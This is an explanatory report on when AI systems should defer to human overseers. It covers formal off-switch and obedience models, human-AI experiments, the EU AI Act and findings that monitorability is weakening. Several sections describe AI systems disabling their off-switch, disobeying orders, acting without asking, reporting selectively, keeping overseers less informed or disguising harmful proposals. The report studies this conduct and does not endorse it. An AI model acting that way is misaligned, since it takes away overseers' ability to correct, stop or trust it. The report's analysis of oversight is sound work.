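An AI system should defer to a person who knows less about the facts if that person's decision is likely to prevent more harm than it causes. This can happen because the person may know more about what the outcome is worth. Researchers have studied this trade-off in simple mathematical models, most of which assume that the person and the system want the same outcome. If nobody can verify that they do, the system's better information may be a reason for caution.

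### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that is considering an action on a person's behalf. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off. Acting at once includes disabling the switch or otherwise getting around the person's control. The action is worth U to the person, and switching off is worth zero. The robot's goal is the best result for the person, but it has only an estimate of how likely each value of U is.

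Suppose the person knows U and always judges correctly. Acting at once is worth E[U], the average of U. Waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)], because the person allows the action if U is positive and stops it if U is negative. Since max(U, 0) is never less than U or 0, its average is never less than E[U] or 0. Waiting is therefore never worse than acting at once or switching off.

Waiting is strictly better than acting or switching off if U could be either positive or negative. The robot avoids the harm that the person would stop and still gains the benefit that the person would allow.

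Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, illustrates this with a digital assistant that may book an expensive hotel. The booking's value to the assistant's owner is equally likely to be anywhere between −40 and 60, so booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If the assistant asks, the owner approves 60 per cent of the time and gains 30 on average in those cases, so asking is worth 18. If the range is −10 to 90 instead, booking without asking is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5. Asking is only slightly better in this case because the owner would rarely refuse.

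The argument requires the person's decision to be linked to U, the value of the action. A power cut that stopped the robot half the time would give no information about U, so the robot would gain nothing by waiting to see whether one happened. A robot that is certain of U also has nothing to learn. It loses nothing by waiting for someone who never makes mistakes, but it should not wait for anyone else.

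In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) model a person who reasons imperfectly and sends messages about their preferences. They confirm that uncertainty is important, since the AI system leaves its off-switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the person wants.

### When the person makes mistakes

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool. The car may have a fault, but a toddler is unlikely to recognise it, so giving the toddler an off-switch would be irresponsible. Whether a machine should defer to a person depends on how the person's mistakes compare with the machine's uncertainty.

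Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 otherwise. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. If the machine instead defers to a person who decides wrongly at rate e, it gains 10 when the person allows a good action and loses 20 when the person allows a bad one. Deferring is therefore worth 8(1 − e) − 4e = 8 − 12e, which is more than 4 if e is below one third.

Now suppose the machine gets better information, which raises the probability that the action is good to 0.95:

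| | 80% chance that the action is good | 95% chance that the action is good |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 4 | 8.5 |
| Defer to a person with error rate e | 8 − 12e | 9.5 − 10.5e |
| Deferring is better if e is below | 33.3% | 9.5% |
| Defer to a person who errs 20% of the time | 5.6 | 7.4 |

The machine should defer to the person in the last row when the action has an 80 per cent chance of being good, but not when it has a 95 per cent chance. The person judges equally well in both cases, but in the second there are fewer bad actions to stop, and the person mistakenly refuses more good ones.

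Only mistaken refusals can make deferring worse than letting the machine act. If a person approves everything, the outcome is the same as if the machine had acted alone. In the 95 per cent case, a person who stops every bad action prevents an average loss of 1, but loses 9.5 times the share of good actions that they also stop. The machine does better without the person if that share is more than about 10.5 per cent.

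People may make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues allow for this with a number β that measures how erratic the person's decisions are. If the machine's uncertainty about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the machine should defer as long as μ is between −σ²/2β and σ²/2β. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond prove this formula in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (2026). The range depends on σ², so halving σ shrinks it to a quarter of its width.

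An overconfident machine is hard to correct. Designers could make a machine defer more by programming it to be less certain than the evidence justifies, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this makes the machine less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from.

A confident machine has so little to gain from deferring that small complications can make deferring the worse choice. In Neth's second hotel example, asking is better by only 0.5. If the assistant mishears "yes" as "no", or the reverse, more than about 1.2 per cent of the time, it does better by booking without asking. The same is true if asking takes more than 0.5 worth of the owner's time and trouble. Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, add that the original game lasts only one round. Over many rounds, a machine that is switched off also loses later opportunities to act and learn.

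Neth also questions whether a machine would always value the information. A system designed to be especially careful about worst cases may avoid evidence that could mislead it. A machine that can learn about the person's preferences another way may disable the switch, gather that information and then decide for itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, and *The Veto Variable* (2026) lists it among the conditions that weaken the result, along with irrational people and overconfident machines.

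### Disobeying an imperfect person

In the off-switch game, the person can only veto the machine's action, but people also give machines orders. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares two robots that receive orders from someone who sometimes chooses badly. One always obeys. The other uses the orders so far to estimate what the person cares about, then takes whichever action looks best on that estimate.

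If the second robot has a correct model and makes the best use of the evidence, it does at least as well on average as the obedient robot, and better unless the person always gives the best order. The whole gain comes from disobedience, because the two robots get the same result whenever the second one carries out an order.

The simulations used ten possible actions and ten features that the person might care about. The robot obeyed less as it learned what the person wanted, until it followed an order only when that was the best available action. When people made more mistakes, the robot took longer to learn what they wanted but eventually gained more by disobeying them.

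The gain can turn into a loss if the robot's model leaves out something the person cares about. Suppose a passenger cares about speed, cost and noise, but the model includes only speed and cost. An order to take a slower, more expensive but quieter route looks like a mistake to the robot, so it disobeys. Milli and colleagues call this loss "rebellion regret". In the simulations, adding irrelevant features to the model did much less damage. The robot was more obedient than necessary but still produced a gain.

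TCAS would have a similar problem if it could overrule the crew. It has no terrain map, so it could not distinguish a crew that sensibly refused to descend towards a ridge from one that failed to respond.

Milli and colleagues suggest a way for a robot to detect features missing from its model. The robot obeys for a trial period, such as ten orders, and checks how often its own estimate would have led it to follow the person's first order. With one common estimation method, a robot with an adequate model should nearly always agree with that order, so if it often disagrees, it should go back to obeying. In simulations, robots that used this check did better than those without it when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

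Milli and colleagues say the long-term goal is a robot that can decide which orders to follow. For now, they advise designers to make robots err towards obedience. Their results support that advice, because disobedience helps only if the robot's model is good enough, and the robot cannot assume that its model is.

### When each side knows something different

The models so far assume the person knows how good the action is, even if they sometimes choose badly. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) considers a person who judges perfectly but lacks some of the machine's information. It finds that the machine should sometimes act without asking, even though both want the same outcome.

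In one example, an AI assistant has some code that will delete files on a person's computer. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. The assistant knows which version the code is for. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth zero:

| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| **Computer runs version 1.0** | +3 | −5 |
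| **Computer runs version 2.0** | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, a person with version 1.0 should refuse, because running the code is worth −1 on average. A person with version 2.0 should agree, because it is worth 2 on average. Always asking is worth 1 on average across both cases.

The pair do better, and their average rises to 7/4, if the assistant runs code for version 1.0 without asking and asks only about code for version 2.0. The assistant sometimes runs code that fails harmlessly, but it also gets the +3 that an uninformed person would have refused. When it does ask, the person can infer that the code is for version 2.0.

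If the assistant could report the code's version, the person would know everything and could choose correctly in all four cases. The average would be 2, and the assistant could always defer. More generally, if one side knows everything the other knows, that side can make the decision, even if it doesn't know everything about the situation.

Garber and colleagues show that giving the person more information can make the machine defer less. In a variant of the file example, the computer may run version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0. If the person can see only the first digit, the assistant should always ask, and the average result is 1. If the person can see the full version number, the assistant should run one type of code without asking and ask only about the other. The average rises to 4/3, and the assistant asks half as often. The person can now make better use of the hint that a request provides, so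 the assistant should reserve requests for the riskier code.

A limited message channel can have the same effect. Garber and colleagues construct cases in which giving the machine one more possible message changes it from always deferring to almost never deferring. Improving the channel never makes the best achievable result worse, but the machine is guaranteed to always be able to defer without loss only if the channel can carry everything it has observed.

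That guarantee assumes the person understands why the machine is asking. If the person ignores that reason and relies only on their own observations, giving them more information can make the result worse, so the machine may do better by keeping them less informed, even though both have the same goal. Garber and colleagues do not know how common such cases are in practice. Their examples show that designers cannot count on more information to produce more deference, but they do not show that it usually backfires.

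### Making a request for review count

A request for review is useful only if the person responds to it. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) describes a warehouse robot about to take an item quickly from a high shelf. The operator knows how much speed and safety matter, but only the robot's sensors can detect a broken shelf bracket. The action is worth an average of 430 if the shelf is sound, but it is worth −840 if the bracket is broken.

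The operator thinks there is a 30 per cent chance of a hazard, so the action seems to be worth 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49. Suppose the robot has detected the broken bracket, but the operator would treat a request for review as routine. The operator would still expect a gain and let the robot continue. Asking reduces the payoff by 100, so a robot that predicts this response carries out the dangerous action without asking, even though it has detected the hazard.

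If the robot and the operator both understand that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, the operator will stop it. The loss is then 100 for asking, instead of 840. The operator needs to understand what the request means but does not need to understand shelf brackets.

A controller can act on a crew's report of "TCAS RA" without knowing the reason for the advisory. A robot's requests for review work in the same way, but they would be much less informative if the robot asked for review of every trivial action.

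Over repeated rounds, the operator may learn from accidents that the robot's proposals are dangerous. The robot can also keep asking until the operator takes its requests seriously. This has drawbacks at first but may prevent later accidents. Tong has not determined how best to combine the two. The model builds on *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025), which is about when to use limited human oversight rather than how a machine learns what people want.

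### Several machines at once

Machines that would each defer when acting alone may not defer when acting together. Agrawal and colleagues describe two AI agents that each control an advertising campaign, and one manager who can stop either. If both campaigns run, they share a budget. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's to be worth −0.48.

If the other campaign is off, each agent prefers to ask the manager, because asking is worth 0.49 and launching at once is worth 0.48. But when both agents are active, asking lets the manager run only the other campaign, which each agent expects to do harm, so both launch without asking. By their own estimates, one agent gets −0.10 and the other gets 0.10, whereas each would have got about 0.4 if both had asked.

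If the value of two actions together is the sum of their separate values, agents that defer individually also defer as a group. In collision avoidance, the values do not add up this way, because the value of one crew's manoeuvre depends on what the other crew does.

### When the machine's aims are uncertain

All these models assume that the machine is designed to achieve the outcome the person wants, even when the two choose different actions. This assumption largely holds for TCAS because it is designed to prevent collisions, which pilots and controllers also want to avoid, and the rule allows for the main dangers that TCAS does not take into account.

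Nobody can yet verify an AI system's aims to a comparable standard. If the system has aims other than the intended ones, better information makes it more effective at pursuing them. It may also report selectively, as advisers in organisations do when their interests differ from their superior's. Even an honest system may have the wrong goal. Garber and colleagues warn that the payoff in their model may not capture everything the person cares about, so a system that avoids shutdown to increase that payoff could still do harm.

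In the earlier example, even a small doubt about the system's aims can make it better to require a person's approval. With a 95 per cent chance that the action is good and a person who errs 20 per cent of the time, acting without approval is worth 8.5 and requiring approval is worth 7.4. Let m be the probability that the system has different aims and always proposes an action worth −20. Acting without approval is then worth 8.5(1 − m) − 20m, and requiring approval is worth 7.4(1 − m) − 4m. Approval is better if m is above about 6.4 per cent. If the harmful action is worth −1,000 instead of −20, the threshold falls to about 0.14 per cent.

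These figures assume that the person catches 80 per cent of the harmful proposals. A system with a large information advantage might disguise them so well that the person approves 90 per cent of them. With a loss of 20, requiring approval would then be worthwhile only if m were above about 35 per cent. The information advantage is therefore a reason not to let an unverified system act freely, but it also makes a veto less effective unless the person can check the system's proposals independently.

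In the off-switch game, the robot decides whether to defer, based on its own beliefs and its goal of helping the person. Carey (2017) objects in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that the first version of an advanced system may contain errors, and that people must be able to redirect it despite them. *New paper*, a summary by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explains that obedience to a shutdown command should depend on as little as possible, for example on one small module that engineers have verified, and should not require the system's whole model of human preferences to be correct.

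In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) proposes another approach, which gives the system several separate goals in a strict order. Deferring to people and preserving access to the off-switch rank above its task. Its deference does not depend on uncertainty about what people want, so it would not become less obedient as it grew more confident. Nayebi proves guarantees for this design, including over many steps, but engineers would still have to build a system that follows that order.

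### The cost of a badly informed veto

The main argument against requiring approval is that people will block useful actions. In the 95 per cent example, a person who stops every bad action but also refuses a fifth of the good ones saves 1 and loses 1.9 on average. Delay adds to the loss. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* argues that avoiding deference to AI systems becomes increasingly uncompetitive and infeasible as they grow more capable. But it makes deference conditional on the systems not scheming against people, which is hard to verify.

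Refusing an action can also be dangerous, but the off-switch game gives switching off a value of zero, as if the person could always stop the machine safely. Suppose switching off has a value of −10 in the original example, where the action has an 80 per cent chance of being good. Deferring is then worth 6 − 18e instead of 8 − 12e, where e is the person's error rate. It is better than acting only if the person errs less than one time in nine, instead of one in three.

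A warehouse robot can usually stand still while someone inspects the shelf, so an unnecessary veto may delay it by only a few minutes. That delay is acceptable if nobody is sure what the robot's goal is. But when an airliner is 15 seconds from another aircraft, there is no time for an inspection, and a controller who blocked its climb could cause a collision.

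## What do experiments and current rules say about people overriding AI?

In experiments, people who can override an AI system usually do better than people working alone, but on average they do worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever is better. People can benefit from knowing something the AI does not, but many use that knowledge badly. Most current rules on AI still leave the final decision to a person, partly because accuracy is not the only thing that matters.

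### People and AI together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that each compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95 per cent of the combinations, a person saw the AI's output and then made the final decision, so most of the results concern people who could overrule the AI.

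The study measures differences in standard deviations, which describe how widely individual results vary. Combinations of people and AI scored 0.64 higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than the better of the person and the AI. By that second comparison, combinations scored 0.46 higher when people were better than the AI and 0.54 lower when the AI was better. They also scored lower in tasks that involved choosing between options, and 0.19 higher in tasks that involved creating something, though that 0.19 gain could be due to chance.

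Two tasks from one of the experiments show both patterns:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in pictures | 73% | 81% | 90% |

In the bird task, the AI got 27 of every 100 pictures wrong and people using it got only 10 wrong, so they must have corrected at least 17 of its mistakes. In the review task, people overrode the AI's correct answers more often than they corrected its mistakes. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI.

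*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeats the same researchers' earlier analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find and read the studies. It covers 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier study. People working with AI scored 0.53 higher than people alone, but 0.35 lower than the better of people alone and AI alone. The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few experiments also tested the AI alone. Results were better when people and AI handled different parts of the work, but this may reflect other differences between the experiments.

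Both studies use a demanding standard, because they identify the better performer after the results are known. An organisation has to choose in advance, and may not know whether its staff or its AI is better at a new task.

### Doctors and forecasters

*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases, some with a language model and some without. The median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76 per cent with the model and 74 per cent without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. The physicians had no extra facts about the patients, because the model worked from the same written cases.

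*From Tool to Teammate* reports a trial with 70 clinicians that gave the AI a more active role. The clinician and the AI assessed each case independently, and the AI then summarised where they agreed and disagreed. Clinicians were right 85 per cent of the time when they saw the AI's opinion first and 82 per cent when they gave their own first, compared with 75 per cent using ordinary resources. The AI alone scored 90 per cent, which was not reliably different from the scores of clinicians working with it. These figures do not isolate the effect of information that only the clinicians had.

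Averages like these can hide how people respond when the AI is wrong, which is when an override matters most. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an older experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent. All of them could see the mammograms, so they had the evidence they needed to reject the wrong suggestions. The researchers had invented the suggestions, so the experiment does not show how often radiologists follow a real product's mistakes.

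In *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026), 77 people forecast events in economics, business and international relations. The error in the table is the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, multiplied by 100. Answering "50 per cent" to every question would score 25.

| Forecasters | Number | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| People without AI | 35 | 14.7 |
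| AI models alone | 4 | 5.5 |
| People who mostly adopted the model's answer | 24 | 10.4 |
| People who used the model to check their own guess | 9 | 31.7 |
| People who worked through the question with the model | 9 | 3.8 |

The people who checked their own guess tended to use the model to confirm what they already thought, and they did worse than if they had answered "50 per cent" every time. The evidence is weak because the two most interesting groups had nine people each. Ming also sorted people into groups after seeing how they worked, so the groups may differ in skill as well as method. The study did not measure whether anyone had information that the models lacked.

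### When the person knows something the AI does not

One of the best arguments for letting people override an AI system is that they may have information it lacks, as bail judges often do. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied judges in a large city in the eastern United States. An algorithm estimated the risk that each defendant would miss a court date or be arrested again, and recommended release or detention. The judges could also consider facts that the algorithm did not use, such as details of the current charge and the defendant's mental health. They overrode 12 per cent of recommendations to release low-risk defendants and 54 per cent of recommendations to detain high-risk ones, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions* (2024).

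A lenient judge releases more defendants, and so will see more misconduct than an equally good strict judge. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm set to release the same share of defendants. They could not observe what detained defendants would have done if released, but they could estimate it because the court assigned cases to strict and lenient judges almost at random.

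At the same release rate, defendants' misconduct rate was 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 per cent, higher under the judges than it would have been under the algorithm. When they overrode the algorithm, 90 per cent of the judges did worse than it and the other 10 per cent did better. Nearly 70 per cent of all judges chose no better than at random.

The difference seems to come from how the judges used their extra information. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker ones put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also became less likely to release defendants after hearing an unrelated case in which someone was arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release. Years of experience did not distinguish the two groups, so a court would need to examine judges' past decisions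 to know whose overrides to trust.

Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, asked 752 people to predict hiring decisions with advice from an AI model. Both the participants and the AI saw each candidate's education and experience. In the second half, the participants also saw a personality rating, which had the largest effect on the correct answer, and the researchers told them that the AI did not have it.

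The new information raised accuracy by 18.2 points among people who saw only the AI's recommendation, but by 15 points among those who also saw its full reasoning. Seeing the reasoning made people agree with the AI more often, even though they knew the AI lacked the most important fact. A shorter version of the reasoning had a similar effect. The participants were not recruitment professionals, who may be harder to persuade.

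*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found a related problem among radiologists. Information about the patient improved their performance on average, but AI predictions did not. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own information.

Suppose a radiologist and an AI system each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80 per cent of the time. If their mistakes were independent, they would be right about 94 per cent of the time when they agreed. If they make the same mistakes because they are reading the same image, the figure stays at 80 per cent. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) shows that treating shared mistakes as independent can make a person's decisions worse even when the AI's advice is informative.

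People may also disagree with an AI system because they value outcomes differently. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026) summarises a study of a bakery where AI support made sales forecasts more accurate and reduced waste, but lowered total sales. A manager who orders more bread than the AI forecasts may be wrong about demand, or may prefer leftover bread to empty shelves.

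### Sending people the doubtful cases

People may be more useful if they review only the cases where the AI is most likely to be wrong. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), an AI rater was right 87.7 per cent of the time and individual human raters 75.1 per cent. When the AI was least confident, its accuracy fell to 60.5 per cent, while people were right 71.3 per cent of the time. Leaving these cases to people and the rest to the AI gave better results than using either alone.

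The overall gain depends on what share of cases go to people. If people handle a tenth of the cases and are 10.8 points more accurate on those, total accuracy rises by about 1.1 points. The method also relies on the AI's confidence matching its accuracy. If the AI is confident but wrong, or hides its uncertainty, nobody reviews the case.

### What an overseer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, define effective oversight by its ability to reduce risk. They set four conditions:

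- **Causal power:** the person can change what the system does or what follows from it.
- **Epistemic access:** the person knows enough about the situation, the risk and the available remedies.
- **Self-control:** the person can choose an action and carry it out, without being too tired or distracted.
- **Fitting intentions:** the person wants to reduce the risk.

On the night of the Überlingen collision, the Karlsruhe controllers had no way to change what happened (causal power) and the Zurich controller didn't know enough about the situation (epistemic access), so neither could provide effective oversight by this definition.

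An overseer with only a few seconds may be unable to understand a warning, or may press the stop button too late. Sterz and colleagues recommend training overseers on examples of the system's mistakes, and suggest that they may judge better if they form their own opinion before seeing the AI's. They also warn that requiring people to explain every override can discourage them from overriding.

Toro-Tobon (2026) writes in *Clinician in the loop* that doctors face this pressure. In his example, an endocrinologist considers a thyroid nodule harmless, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. Following the tool may lead to an unnecessary biopsy. Overriding it means documenting the reasons and reassuring the patient, and if the tool is right, the patient is harmed. Toro-Tobon argues that this arrangement shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors without giving patients a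 dependable safeguard.

Ben Green argues more broadly in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that requiring human oversight does little to prevent harm if people cannot reliably catch an algorithm's mistakes. The requirement may even make matters worse, because it gives agencies a reason to adopt flawed algorithms and a way to avoid accountability for the results. Green wants evidence that people can do the job before an agency relies on them. That is reasonable, since regulators test TCAS before they require crews to obey it. But Sterz and colleagues point out that people do sometimes catch automated systems' errors, so whether oversight works may depend on the task.

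### Who has the last word under current rules

The main rules on AI differ both in who makes the final decision and in why:

| Rule | Who has the last word | Main ground |
|---|---|---|
| European rule on TCAS | TCAS over the controller, unless the manoeuvre would endanger the aircraft | Reliability at one urgent task |
| Article 14 of the EU's AI Act | The person overseeing the system | Reducing risks to health, safety and fundamental rights |
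| EASA's approach to AI | Depends on the level of automation | How the person and the system divide the work |
| Anthropic's constitution for Claude | People with legitimate authority to oversee the model, though it may refuse to help | Nobody can yet verify an AI system's values |

Article 14 applies to high-risk systems, which include some used in hiring, policing and education. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to disregard or reverse the system's output and to stop the system safely. They must also be aware of people's tendency to rely too much on automation. The article does not specify when they should override the system, so an override is valid even if the system had better information.

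The EU has postponed these duties to December 2027 for most stand-alone systems and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. In a talk published by the University of Oxford (2026), the legal scholar Johann Laux observes that the Act places heavy demands on overseers, who must protect health, safety and fundamental rights at once.

Article 14 does not apply directly to aircraft equipment, but the EU must take its requirements into account in aviation rules. In a March 2024 concept paper, EASA classified AI systems by how much authority their users keep. Users have full authority over systems that only assist them, share authority with systems that work more independently, and have little or none at the highest level of automation. EASA began to turn this approach into formal rules with a proposal in November 2025. A TCAS advisory would be hard to place on this scale, because the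 pilots fly the manoeuvre themselves but are not free to reject it.

In a constitution published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude, its family of AI models, to give very high priority to not undermining legitimate human oversight. Claude may object to an instruction and refuse to carry it out, but it should not resist correction or shutdown through deception, sabotage or escape. The TCAS rule similarly distinguishes declining an advisory from manoeuvring against it.

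Anthropic's reason is that training is imperfect, so a model could have harmful values without being aware of it, and people cannot yet check whether it does. This reason does not depend on people knowing more than Claude. Even if Claude is confident that it is right, and is in fact right, the people overseeing it may not have the evidence to know that, so Anthropic wants it to behave in a way that they can trust on the evidence they do have. The constitution is a company's guidance for training its models and, unlike Article 14, gives no one a legal right.

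### Overseers are losing information

People increasingly use other AI systems to help oversee AI agents, because an agent may take more steps than a person can read. These monitors examine the agent's actions and often its chain of thought, the text in which it works through a problem. The UK government's AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell from such evidence what a system is doing and whether it is working as intended.

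*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) reported that many of the properties that make leading models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. The findings come from the institute's tests of models before release. In May, the institute had warned that the weakening was likely without effective intervention.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) adds that developers cannot yet guarantee that agents will behave as intended, and that one incident happened during the institute's own testing. These findings mean that oversight is more necessary but less effective. An overseer may still have the formal power to stop an agent but be less able to tell when to use it.

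The experiments on doctors, judges and forecasters measured how often people improved the advice of systems meant to help them, and how often they made it worse. Even if people are good at correcting such systems' unintentional mistakes, that is poor evidence that they could catch deliberate deception by an agent with its own aims.

### Keeping the veto, limiting it or informing it

Some people would let humans veto an AI's decisions no matter how much more the AI knows. The best argument for this is Anthropic's, that nobody can yet verify a model's aims. The argument holds even if vetoes lower average accuracy, because preventing one disaster can outweigh many small mistakes, as in the formal models of deference. But a person has to recognise the disaster to prevent it, and the mammogram experiment shows how easily even experts can accept a wrong suggestion.

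Others would let AI decide alone where it has proved better. According to Medical Economics, an essay in the medical journal *JAMA* argues that if AI consistently outperforms doctors, having doctors correct it is likely to make care worse. Epocrates reports that the essay makes an exception for radiology, because AI alone has not reliably outperformed doctors there. Limiting AI's authority to tasks where it has proved better resembles the narrow precedence that aviation gives TCAS.

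But much of the medical evidence comes from written cases. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) accepts that on complex reasoning, AI alone can outperform doctors who use it, but notes that such studies do not cover the breadth or depth of clinical practice. A written case already contains the facts somebody thought important. With a real patient, a doctor has to notice those facts first, and may see something that never reaches the AI. The bail study is stronger evidence because it used real decisions and judges who had information of their own. It supports limiting most judges' overrides, but removing all overrides would lose the better decisions of the 10 per cent of judges who outperformed the algorithm.

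CASTAC's article on Überlingen sums up the TCAS rule as "Obey the machine", and reports that the Tupolev's crew had no simulator training with TCAS. On that account, giving a machine precedence is not enough unless people have practised following it. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, compares the design philosophies of Airbus and Boeing as a case study of how technical design can lead people to rely too much on automation. Airbus's flight computers normally prevent pilots from exceeding certain limits, while Boeing has traditionally let pilots override such protections.

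There are also reasons to reject TCAS as a model for AI. Ladkin opposed requiring pilots to obey even TCAS before researchers knew when its algorithms would fail, and that is harder to establish for modern AI. Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* contrasts older algorithms that follow fixed rules with deep-learning systems that work with probabilities and can develop unexpected behaviour. TCAS is of the older kind, so engineers can examine the rule behind any advisory. But Htin also criticises regulators for instinctively adding a person whenever a machine might make a mistake, so this contrast does not by itself justify a human veto.

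Another option is to give the overseer better information before deciding who should have the last word. The results with doubtful cases support this, as does the finding that radiologists benefit from knowing more about the patient. But in the hiring experiment, people used their own knowledge less after reading the AI's reasoning. An overseer needs information that helps to test the AI's recommendation, such as a fact the AI did not have or a record of when it tends to fail. A fuller explanation of the recommendation may only make it more persuasive.
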